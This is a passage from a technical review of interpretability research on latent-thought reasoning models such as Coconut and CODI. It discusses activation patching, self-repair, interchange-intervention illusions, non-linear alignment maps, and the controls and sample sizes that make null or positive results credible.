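In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers on intact sequences of this kind and then corrupted 10% to 90% of the numbers. To find where the corruption mattered, they put states from the intact run into the corrupted run and measured how much the correct answer's logit changed. At the first layer of a ten-layer model, the effect per position was about 20 times larger at corrupted numbers than at intact ones. A few layers later, the effect was larger at intact positions. Near the final layer, almost all of the effect was at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. The effect also moved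 from corrupted to intact positions in five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

Changing the state at a given position can therefore have an effect at one layer and none at a later one, probably because other positions have already received the information they use from it. Editing a latent thought could give a false null for the same reason if the edit comes only after later thoughts have read it.

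### Self-repair

Sometimes other parts of a model change their behaviour when one part fails. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's importance by its direct and total effects. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output from another prompt and all later layers recompute. They used replacements from 15 other prompts because single replacements gave noisy results.

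For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose a useful input. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than before. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. They occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected was the cause.

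Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads and ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, they replaced one head's output at a time over a million tokens of the model's training data, and they ran similar tests on models up to Llama-7B. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. For each head, they averaged this over the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, the model did better without the head.

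Part of the repair is a side effect of the normalisation just before the logits. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, and one head contributes 1 of that. If removing the head also makes the final state 5% smaller, normalisation scales the remaining 9 up to 9 / 0.95 = 9.47. The logit falls by 0.53 instead of 1, although no other component has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

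Another part comes from components that normally cancel some of what the head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and this causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In GPT-2 small, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on the sentences about Mary and John to two heads that suppress names in this way.

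I would not count this cancellation as a false null. Before the edit, the head and the response to it together added only 0.3, so a fall of 0.3 correctly measures the head's total effect. A real backup, by contrast, starts contributing only when the original fails. McGrath and colleagues saw both, and by layer 23 of 32 almost all of the compensation came from reduced cancellation.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) finds similar behaviour in newer models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When one layer's contribution in Llama 3.1 8B was doubled, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When the contribution was removed, the next layer often wrote in the same direction, as if to replace it. GPT-2 didn't show this reversal, so results from GPT-2 versions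 of Coconut and CODI may not carry over to Llama versions. However, these experiments edit layers and heads at one position, and don't establish that one latent thought compensates when another is changed.

### Answers too confident to flip

The flip rate misses any shift that doesn't change the answer, which can include large shifts when the model is confident. Suppose the correct answer's logit is 6 higher than that of its only serious rival, which gives it a probability of 99.8%. An edit that reduces this lead to 2 lowers the probability to 88%, but the model still gives the same answer. If the lead had started at 3, the same reduction of 4 would have changed the answer.

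Flip rates therefore depend on how confident a model was before the edit. This could explain part of Li and colleagues' finding that stronger base models have lower flip rates, since stronger models are probably more confident. Changes in probability also depend on the starting value. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

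### When the null is true

Even so, many null results are probably true. On the logic puzzles of ProsQA, truncation has already shown that models can lose their latent thoughts with almost no drop in performance. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) examined why in *The Illusion of Superposition?*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models with Coconut's staged training, and also trained small transformers from scratch to use latent thoughts. They then removed all the thoughts. For the fine-tuned models, they compared the log-probabilities of the two candidate answers, so a badly worded reply could not count as a mistake.

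| Model | Accuracy with thoughts | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-360M, fine-tuned | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 layers, from scratch | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 layers, from scratch | 96.9% | 33.2% |
| 8 layers, from scratch | 83.4% | 67.9% |
| 12 layers, from scratch | 71.7% | 54.4% |

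(The figures for models trained from scratch are averages over three training runs.)

The logit lens showed a matching difference between the two models. In the fine-tuned GPT-2, the final answer dominated from the first reasoning position onward. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that the model gets the answer from the question in one pass and then copies it through the latent thoughts. In the two-layer model trained from scratch, the next category on the path dominated at intermediate steps, with some probability on neighbouring categories that did not lead to the answer, so this model does seem to work through the puzzle in its latent thoughts.

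The comparison doesn't prove that pretraining causes the shortcut. The models trained from scratch solved a simplified version of the puzzles with a vocabulary of 40 symbols, and they were also trained differently, to name the first category on the path after one thought, the second after two, and so on. Without any thoughts, such a model may name a category near the start of the path instead of the final answer. This would explain why one two-layer model scored only 13.8% without its thoughts, when guessing between two candidates would give 50%. Removing the thoughts also reduces accuracy less in deeper models, and the results vary widely between training runs. One four-layer model still scored 61.8% without its thoughts.

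Latent thoughts can also matter on a few questions without changing average accuracy much. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model answered 17 of 500 questions correctly with its latent thoughts and wrongly without them. On these questions, the final answer did not dominate in the latent thoughts.

Attention patterns fit the idea that the null result depends on the task. Cui and colleagues looked at which tokens Coconut attended to most when it gave its answer. In a ProsQA example, these tokens were all in the question, while in a GSM8K example, most were latent thoughts. Two examples are little evidence by themselves, but they agree with the truncation results.

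Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, tested a larger model, a version of Qwen3-14B trained to choose chess moves after four latent thoughts. It made a legal move in 48 of 100 test positions. The count was also 48 when all four thoughts were replaced with the same average vector, and when they were replaced with random noise of a similar length. It fell to 44 when the thoughts were removed and to 1 when they were replaced with zeros. After reinforcement learning, the average vector and the noise still made no detectable difference, even in a repeat with 1,000 positions.

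Because Kshirsagar replaced all four thoughts together, a copy of the information in another thought can't explain the result. But the model still had access to the board, and may have relied on it when the thoughts held nothing usable. Replacing the thoughts with ones from a different board would be a stricter test. The model also chose the chess engine's preferred move only about 10% of the time, roughly as often as random legal moves would match it, so the original thoughts may have contained little reasoning.

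### Telling an unused state from a backed-up one

The simplest way to detect redundant copies is to edit several states at once. Six thoughts give only 15 pairs and 63 possible combinations, so an experimenter can try them all. The edits should be consistent with each other. If thoughts 2 and 4 both hold 22, replacing both with states for 28 should change the answer from 39 to 13, but replacing only one leaves them in conflict, and the model may give either answer. An experimenter can also damage all six thoughts and restore one at a time, which takes only six runs. If restoring a thought this way recovers the answer, but damaging it alone has no effect, there is probably a copy of it elsewhere.

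To find out whether the question is the backup, the experimenter can block attention to the question from every position after the edited thought. Blocking only the answer's access isn't enough, because a later thought could still recompute the value and pass it on. The experimenter should compare the result with a run that has the same block but no edit, since the block alone may ruin the answer. Liang and Pan's arithmetic model, for example, takes x3 from the question and not from its thoughts, so one would block only x1 and x2. The state at x3 may still hold some of their information, though, because it comes after them.

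A model that has never trained with blocked attention may handle it badly. *Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize* (2026) describes a visual reasoning model whose training gradually stops the answer from attending to the image and the question, so the information has to pass through the latent thoughts. This training makes the block familiar, but it also teaches the model to depend on its latent thoughts, so the result would not show whether a model without that training also depends on them.

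Self-repair is usually incomplete, so logit differences can reveal a backup even when no answer flips. Suppose an edit would reduce a logit lead of 6 by 4, but other components restore 70% of the loss. The lead falls by only 1.2, to 4.8, and the probability drops from 99.8% to 99.2%. That drop in probability is easy to miss, but a consistent fall of 1.2 in the logit difference would be noticeable.

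| Situation | Edit all thoughts together | Edit one thought with the question blocked | Logit difference after editing one thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't use the thoughts | No change | No further change | No shift |
| Another thought holds a copy | Answer changes | Little change | Small shift or none |
| Later states recompute the value from the question | Little change | Answer changes | Small shift or none |
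| The answer is very confident | May change | May change | Clear shift |

Removing all the thoughts can't show whether the fine-tuned Coconut models ignore them on ProsQA, because the question may supply the same information. One could test this by transplanting all the thoughts from one puzzle into another that differs only in which candidate is correct. If the answer or the logit difference moves toward the donor puzzle's correct candidate, the model uses its thoughts even though it can answer without them.

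## How can an edit succeed without revealing what the model computes?

An edit can change the answer exactly as predicted, but only through a hidden pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs. Such an edit controls the output without explaining how the model normally produces it. This is the opposite mistake to a false null, in which a test misses a state that the model uses.

### A patch through an unused unit

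Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden units and outputs x again:

(a, b, c) = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·a + 2·b + 1·c

Unit a holds the input, but nothing uses it. The output includes twice the value of unit b, but b is 0 for every input, so only unit c affects the output.

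Suppose an experimenter copies a single direction v, a vector of length 1, from a donor run into a recipient run. Only the recipient's component along v changes:

h′ = h_recipient + (v·h_donor − v·h_recipient) v

Let v be (1, 1, 0)/√2, which lies halfway between a and b. The donor input is 5 and the recipient input is 1.

1. The donor's state is (5, 0, 5), and its component along v is 5/√2.
2. The recipient's state is (1, 0, 1), and its component along v is 1/√2.
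3. The difference is 4/√2. Multiplying it by v gives (2, 2, 0).
4. Adding this to the recipient's state gives (3, 2, 1).
5. The output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

The network now gives the donor's output, as it would if v carried the input. But unit c still holds 1, and the extra 4 comes entirely from unit b, which is 0 in every ordinary run.

| What the experimenter copies | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
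| Unit a | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit b | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Units a and b together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction between a and b | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Unit c | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Copying both units, a and b, in full leaves the output unchanged, but copying only one direction within them changes it completely. That direction varies with the input because of a and affects the output because of b, so patching along it lets a difference in a change b. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like a "causally disconnected" and one like b "dormant".

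### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this pattern in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John, which the model should complete with the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

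They searched for the position signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find the direction that best produces the desired output when transferred. Then they copied states between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The table shows the percentage of the correct name's logit lead over the other name that each patch removed. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and a negative percentage means the lead grew.

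| What they copied | Lead removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction found in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction found in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The feed-forward block has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so changing its hidden activations along at least 2,304 dimensions can't affect the model. Yet when the experimenters removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, most of its effect disappeared, as it would in the toy network if they removed a from the direction between a and b.

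The test sentences had different names, objects, places and templates from those used in the search, so overfitting to particular sentences doesn't explain the result. The search also found a direction with a stronger effect after the experimenters replaced the block's weights with random matrices.

By contrast, the direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect without the part that has no effect on the name-copying heads. Its cosine similarity to the direction that most affects those heads' attention was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Makelov and colleagues therefore accept it as a faithful representation of name position.

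They found the same illusion in GPT-2 XL's recall of facts. Copying one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but copying the whole feed-forward activation had almost no effect. They also showed that a popular method of editing facts, which makes a small change to a feed-forward block's output matrix, is nearly equivalent to an intervention on one direction in layers 20 to 35. This explains why such edits can work in layers that don't seem to store the fact. A successful edit is enough for someone who only wants to change the fact, but it doesn't show that the layer stored it.

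### Wu and colleagues' reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that only partly affect later layers, since nothing in training prevents it. A direction that captures how a network represents something will therefore usually have a component with no effect on later layers, and finding one is no reason to dismiss the direction.

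They support this with the toy network. Everyone agrees that unit c, the direction (0, 0, 1), is faithful. But the output reads the direction (0, 2, 1), so c splits into a read part (0, 0.4, 0.2) and an unread part (0, −0.4, 0.8). Copying c from the donor gives 5, but copying only its read part gives 1.8, a loss of four-fifths of the effect. The faithful direction therefore fails the test for illusions.

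This calculation depends on leaving the read part at its shortened length. If we rescale it to length 1, as is normal when patching a direction, the output is 5 again and the gap vanishes, although Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would widen it. The illusory direction also gives 5 under the rescaled test. The toy output reads only one direction, so copying that direction always transfers the whole output. In this network, the test therefore either rejects the faithful direction or accepts the illusory one. It can discriminate better in GPT-2, where the output matrix reads up to 768 directions.

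A deeper objection is that the toy network has more than one correct description. Replace a and b with the coordinates p = (a + b)/√2 and q = (a − b)/√2. The output becomes

√2·p − √2·q + c = x − x + x

In these coordinates, no path is dormant. Two paths carry x and a third carries −x. The patch changes the first path from 1 to 5, so the sum becomes 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. The weights and the patch are the same as before, so the patch alone cannot show whether the network has an unused unit or two active paths that cancel.

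Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from real models weak. The direction in GPT-2's feed-forward block changed only 4.2% of answers, on a task the model gets right 91.6% of the time. They regard this as a failure to find any structure. An edit can also remove a large percentage of the correct name's lead while barely changing its probability. If that probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half the lead is gone but the answer is the same. In the factual experiments, each direction was trained on a single pair of facts. The search could succeed by learning to return the donor's answer, and the resulting direction would probably fail on any other pair.

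The last criticism is convincing. The criticism about tiny leads matters less here, because the correct name normally led by about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that lead cuts the odds to roughly 6 to 1, which is a real effect even if it rarely changes the answer. Makelov and colleagues also point out that several components usually contribute to such a signal.

### What the two sides still dispute

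The two groups agree on the algebra and, broadly, on the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the name task and changed about 70% of answers by editing the residual stream and 4% by editing the feed-forward block. The groups disagree about which description of the network to prefer when several fit.

Makelov and colleagues prefer the interpretation in which the feed-forward block is idle. By their argument, a similar direction should exist in every feed-forward block between two components that communicate, and it would be surprising if all those blocks contributed to the task in ways that cancel almost exactly. The result with random weights supports their view, since random weights have learned nothing about names. But they acknowledge that they are assuming attention heads and feed-forward blocks are meaningful units. If an analyst may mix activations from different components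 into new coordinates, as in the toy network, it is much harder to call any direction illusory.

The two sides now disagree less. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) published the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* in the same year as the reply, and Atticus Geiger co-wrote both. The conference version attributes the effect to "naïve approaches" to patching directions and reports that it is strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

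### With a flexible enough map, almost any algorithm fits

DAS looks for linear directions, but a network might store a value nonlinearly. A researcher can instead train an invertible map from the hidden state to new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates between two runs, and map the result back. If the network then gives the answer that a proposed algorithm would give after the corresponding swap, the researcher concludes that the network implements the algorithm. The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

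Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is uninformative if the map can be any reversible function, because under fairly mild conditions any algorithm that solves the task then fits any network that solves it. The set of inputs must be countable, different inputs must produce different hidden states, each layer must have a state that produces each output, and the network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

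In the arithmetic task, the usual algorithm computes s2 = x1·x2 + 1 and then s2·x3 + 1. Another algorithm computes r = x2·x3 first and then x1·r + x3 + 1. On the input (3, 7, 4), r is 28 and the result is 3·28 + 4 + 1 = 89, which is again 39 modulo 50. The two algorithms always agree on ordinary inputs, but they differ after a swap. With (5, 6, 9) as the donor, swapping s2 into the run on (3, 7, 4) should give 25, while swapping r should give 17. If the theorem's conditions hold, one map makes the network output 25, another makes it output 17, and both also pass the test on all other pairs.

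An edit can succeed without revealing what the model computes because each hidden state identifies its input. A flexible map can therefore use the donor's and recipient's states to compute the algorithm's answer itself, instead of relying on the network to compute it, and then output a state that makes the network give that answer.

Such maps can be trained in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on identifying which of two people in a sentence received something. Non-linear maps reached perfect or nearly perfect interchange accuracy even in models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map fitted the algorithm equally well before and after.

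Restricting the map makes high scores somewhat more informative. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, the scores followed the model's real ability much more closely and came near 100% only once the model was fully trained. But a linear map finds only values that the network stores linearly, and they could not prove that this restriction is the right one. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

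Testing on new values is another way to limit which maps can succeed. The non-linear map scored low when the test sentences contained names it had never seen. For the arithmetic task, one could train the map on some values of s2 and test it on others. A map that has memorised how to produce particular answers should fail, while one that has found the model's own representation has a good chance of working.

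A version of this problem arises in philosophy, where early accounts held that a physical system performs a computation if some mapping matches its states to the computation's steps. Critics replied that such mappings are too easy to find. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) also require the mapping to preserve the effects of interventions. They add that which mappings to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction, a view that fits the result with unseen names.

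### Linear maps can mislead too

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that an edit can succeed without revealing what the model computes, even when it must use a linear map. They tested a deliberately absurd hypothesis by training an intervention on Pythia-1B to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb is singular or plural, as in "the woman next to the counter are". Neither English nor the model follows such a rule. But one direction in the model's hidden states separates men from women, and another pushes the verb toward the plural. The intervention joined these directions with a linear map, and swapping the combined feature changed the verb as the false rule predicts.

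The second example is a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units to the tens. If Llama-3.1-8B does the same, replacing its carry signal with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Using rotations alone, researchers could not find such a signal. Adding a linear map on just two dimensions produced a feature that controlled the tens digit well.

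However, the direction that registered the carry was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. Deleting both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on sums from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12%, give or take 0.13 points. The feature may therefore contribute slightly, and self-repair could also hide some of its importance, but the model can still add without it.

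These cases extend the original illusion because the model may use both directions for unrelated purposes, so neither has to be unread or dormant. The edited state may also resemble states that the model reaches on other inputs, so checking whether it is off-distribution might not expose the problem.

### When a part does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, treat it as a warning sign when copying one direction has a larger effect than copying the entire state. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

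The toy network is linear, so the effects of copying each direction add up exactly to the effect of copying everything. Copying the illusory direction changes the output by +4, copying the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 changes it by −4, and copying c changes it by +4, for a total of +4. In GPT-2's feed-forward block, copying one direction removed 46.7% of the lead, while copying the whole activation increased the lead by 8%. If the effects roughly add up there too, copying the rest of the activation would increase the lead by about 55%.

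Much of the excess comes from how researchers search for directions. DAS usually trains on a loss that keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, so the search tends to find directions with the largest possible effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the loss to target the effect of replacing the whole input. Across fourteen models, this brought the learned direction's effect on the last state before the output from far above that target to close to it. By their standard, even the accepted direction in GPT-2's residual stream looks somewhat inflated, since it removed 140.7% of the lead, compared with 123.6% for the whole state. A direction with an inflated effect isn't necessarily spurious, but the excess isn't evidence for it.

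### From control to explanation

An experimenter can claim control by showing that an edit reliably produces an output. An explanation also requires showing that, on ordinary inputs, later layers read the same thing that varies with the input. In both the toy network and the carry example, the edit creates this link.

Tracing the link in the unedited model gives the most direct evidence for an explanation. Makelov and colleagues found which attention heads write to the direction in the residual stream and showed that the direction nearly matches what later heads read. If the explanation is right, deleting the direction should also damage the model's ability, unless the model has a backup, and the edit should give the right answers in situations that the search never covered.

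Suppose someone trains a one-direction edit to a latent thought in the arithmetic model, using only inputs with x3 = 4. Changing s2 from 22 to 31 should move the answer from 39 to 25. The edit could do this by changing s2 or by adding four times the change in s2 directly to the answer, since 39 + 36 = 75, which is 25 modulo 50. With x3 = 5, the original answer is 11. Changing s2 to 31 would now give 31·5 + 1 = 156, which is 6 modulo 50, while adding 36 to the answer would give 47.

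The flip rates that Chang and colleagues report are another reason for caution. Each of their two edits to the second thought changed more than a fifth of answers, while transplanting all six thoughts changed only 2.5%. If these figures cover the same model and questions, a small edit to one thought changed roughly nine times as many answers as replacing the whole sequence. This comparison differs slightly from Tanyel and Ayvaz's, because neither edit copies part of the transplanted thoughts. But it suggests that the edits move the thought in directions in which thoughts from real problems rarely differ, as one would expect of a gradient step.

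A whole-sequence transplant is less vulnerable to the dormant-pathway problem. It changes every direction at once, using hidden states from an ordinary donor run, so a unit that is 0 in all ordinary runs stays 0 after the transplant. It also involves no search, so no training objective can inflate the effect.

A transplant can still succeed without revealing what the model computes, because it combines the donor's thoughts with the recipient's question. Suppose a later unit computes the difference between the s2 in the thoughts and the s2 computed from the question. In ordinary runs the two agree and the unit is 0. After a transplant from (5, 6, 9) into (3, 7, 4), the unit becomes 31 − 22 = 9. If later layers read it, it may change the answer even though it never contributes in ordinary runs. An experimenter could look for such units by recording which units respond after transplants but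 never in ordinary runs.

A transplant also gives less information about where a value is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that a network and an algorithm can agree under matching interventions without this showing where the network represents each variable. If a transplant gives the answer 25, s2 was probably somewhere in the six thoughts, but it could be in any of them and in any direction. One can narrow this down by starting with the transplant, then copying single thoughts, and only then searching for a direction within a thought that has an effect when copied whole. The effect of each larger transfer is a reference for how much effect the next, smaller one should have.

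## Which controls and sample sizes make a result credible?

Several patterns that researchers have taken as signs of latent reasoning also appear in models that never feed a hidden state back. Aswal and colleagues showed this with matched controls, models that differ from a latent reasoning model in one respect only. They trained Coconut and CODI on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and tested them on 500 ProsQA puzzles and the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. Their controls were

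- a pause model, which has Coconut's format and staged training, but fills the thought positions with learned vectors that are the same for every question
- a mixed-stage model, which feeds states back as Coconut does, but at each training step has a 30% chance of practising a stage other than the current one
- the base model without further training, and a model trained on written reasoning, both with thought positions forced into their input.

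### Patterns that appear without the mechanism

If Coconut searches several paths in parallel, as Hao and colleagues proposed, its early thoughts should spread probability over several categories and its later ones should settle on those that lead to the answer. Aswal and colleagues stopped each model after k thoughts and measured which of the categories k steps from the start of the puzzle it would name next. The table shows how often the GPT-2 models' most probable category led to the answer.

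| Thoughts | Puzzles | Coconut | Pause model | Mixed-stage model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 461 | 65.1% | 64.9% | 90.7% |
| 2 | 486 | 63.2% | 71.6% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 439 | 85.2% | 88.6% | 86.6% |
| 4 | 182 | 92.9% | 97.3% | 70.9% |

The pause model settles on the right path at least as well as Coconut, although it feeds nothing back. The mixed-stage model does feed states back, and it gets worse with depth. The pattern therefore seems to come from the training schedule. On Llama, the pause model again matched Coconut, but the mixed-stage model no longer declined steadily. (Only 182 puzzles offer a choice four steps out, so part of the rise may reflect a change of puzzles.)

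Arithmetic gave a similar result. When the logit lens is applied at successive positions of CODI on GPT-2, the decoded token matches an intermediate result in 75%, 0.5%, 73%, 0.4% and 71% of problems. But the match rate also alternates in the model trained on written reasoning, which had no latent training (52%, 7%, 41%, 10% and 39%). Over all positions, the pause model has more matches (62.1%) than CODI (41.5%). On Llama, CODI's regular alternation disappears. The mixed-stage Llama solves 51.7% of the problems but has matches at only 9.0% of positions, while Coconut solves 33.2% and has matches at 72.5%.

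These comparisons show that neither feedback nor CODI's training method is needed to produce the patterns. The readable numbers could still be useful, because the pause model's layers can attend to the question, work out an intermediate result and store it at a thought position. Aswal and colleagues also argue against an ordered scratchpad because the third thought, for example, rarely matches the third step. But a model that stored one result at every second thought would fail that test even if its results were in order.

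As another control for readouts, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the latent thoughts not only for a correct solution but also for five solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. If the wrong solutions turned up as often as a correct one, the search would be too permissive to be informative.

### Use of the thoughts comes in degrees

Aswal and colleagues then removed all the thoughts. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and the number of problems each model solved in only one of the two conditions.

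| Model | With thoughts | Without | Solved only with | Solved only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, GPT-2 | 26.4% | 21.4% | 95 | 29 |
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 35.7% | 7.7% | 391 | 21 |
| Mixed-stage, GPT-2 | 30.8% | 39.1% | 74 | 184 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 41.8% | 24.8% | 297 | 72 |
| Pause, Llama | 26.8% | 3.9% | 315 | 14 |
| Coconut, Llama | 33.2% | 12.1% | 307 | 28 |
| Mixed-stage, Llama | 51.7% | 49.4% | 95 | 64 |
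| CODI, Llama | 44.6% | 23.5% | 317 | 39 |

(The paper's main table gives 25.6% instead of 24.8% for CODI on GPT-2.)

On ProsQA, removing the latent thoughts made almost no difference, except in the mixed-stage GPT-2 model, which fell from 96.0% to 91.8%. On GSM8K, the same model improved by 8.3 points without them, to 39.1%, close to the written-reasoning model's 41.9%. This is probably because mixed-stage training keeps returning to the early stages, so the model may write out the steps when it has no latent thoughts.

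Removing latent thoughts shows only whether a model can perform the task without them, so Aswal and colleagues also tested whether it uses them when they are present. They ran each model on a question with a different answer, restored states from the original run, and measured how far the output returned to the original. With GPT-2, restoring all of Coconut's thoughts reversed about 69% of the change on GSM8K and 7% on ProsQA. For CODI on GSM8K, the figure was 48%. They conclude that models use latent thoughts to varying degrees, and that a yes-or-no test of use is too crude.

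### A few sensitive directions

To find where in a thought this influence lies, Aswal and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss for each test question and kept the few directions that account for 95% of the gradients' total squared size. In GPT-2, whose states have 768 dimensions, this took about 12 directions for Coconut and 33 for CODI on ProsQA, and 127 for Coconut and 36 for CODI on GSM8K. In Llama, whose states have 2,048 dimensions, it took 2 for each on ProsQA, and 303 for Coconut and 168 for CODI on GSM8K.

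They then deleted these directions from the thoughts and compared the result with deleting equally many random ones. Coconut on GPT-2 fell from 35.7% to 9.2% on GSM8K, but only to 34.6% when random directions were deleted. CODI on Llama fell from 44.4% to 11.3%, but scored 44.6% with random directions deleted.

The random-direction control is fair for Coconut on GPT-2, where the part of a thought in the sensitive directions has 37% of the thought's length and the part in an equal number of random directions would have about √(127/768) = 41%. For CODI on Llama, the figures are 55% and about √(168/2,048) = 29%. The real edit is then nearly twice as large as the control, so part of its effect may come from its size. A control for this kind of edit has to match the distance moved as well as the number of directions.

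Nor do a few directions always carry most of the influence. Deleting them from Coconut on Llama cost 1.9 points, although removing the thoughts cost 21.2. (The edit left the last thought alone, which may explain part of the gap.)

On ProsQA, deleting the sensitive directions changed almost nothing, but multiplying the component of Coconut's thoughts along them by 100 flipped 34.4% of answers on GPT-2, compared with 1.2% for random directions. Aswal and colleagues count this as evidence of graded influence. It is better evidence of control, since the edit makes a thought nearly three times its normal length. Multiplying the component by 10 flipped only 0.2% of answers.

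The geometry also differed between base models. On GPT-2, Coconut's sensitive directions hardly changed from one thought to the next on ProsQA, where the thoughts matter little, but changed much more on GSM8K. Their average overlap was 0.97 on ProsQA and 0.51 on GSM8K, where 1 means identical. This suggested that the directions change more when the thoughts have more influence. The pattern did not hold on Llama, where the overlap was 0.86 on ProsQA and 0.93 on GSM8K.

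### Which control removes which explanation?

| Test | Control | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | A model trained on the same data that answers at once | Training raised accuracy, and the thoughts added nothing |
| Truncation | A pause model with equally many positions | Extra positions help even without feedback |
| Directional edit | Random directions at the same angle | Any disturbance of that size changes the answer |
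| Directional edit | An equal step toward a wrong answer | An edit at that position can promote any answer |
| Transplant | A donor with the same answer | The model only copies a finished answer |
| Transplant | An unrelated donor | Thoughts from any problem would have the same effect |
| Transplant | The donor's thoughts in shuffled order | The order of the thoughts doesn't matter |
| Transplant | Random vectors of equal length | Any vectors of normal length would have the same effect |

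For truncation, the training data must include the written solutions, as it did for the three-mode models. Joint training weakened those models' latent mode on arithmetic, so a safer control is a separate model trained both to write solutions and to answer immediately, but tested only on answering immediately.

Same-answer donors are easiest to construct from templates. The problem about 11 pails of 5 litres and a donor with 5 pails of 11 litres both have the answer 55. If the recipient's answer changes to 5 · 5 = 25, the transplant has carried over the number of pails, and copying a finished answer can't explain the change.

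A single control can lead to the wrong conclusion. *CALR* tested RoT, a model trained to produce latent vectors resembling features of an image of the written solution. Removing these vectors or replacing them with random ones of equal length cut accuracy from 43% to 1%. But accuracy stayed at 42% with vectors from another problem and at 43% with a constant. RoT therefore needs suitable vectors in those positions, but it hardly matters which problem they come from. Either of the first two tests alone would have suggested that RoT reasons in its vectors. A second model, DLR-SFT, stayed between 51% and 53% under all four changes.

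### How precise is a percentage?

For a share p of n independent cases, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

Chang and colleagues do not report how many pairs they used in their transplants. If they used all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, their flip rate of 2.5% is 33 answers, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 3.3%. Their 48.3% can't be a share of those 33 answers, because 15 would be 45.5% and 16 would be 48.5%. Either they used a different number of pairs or the 48.3% measures something else.

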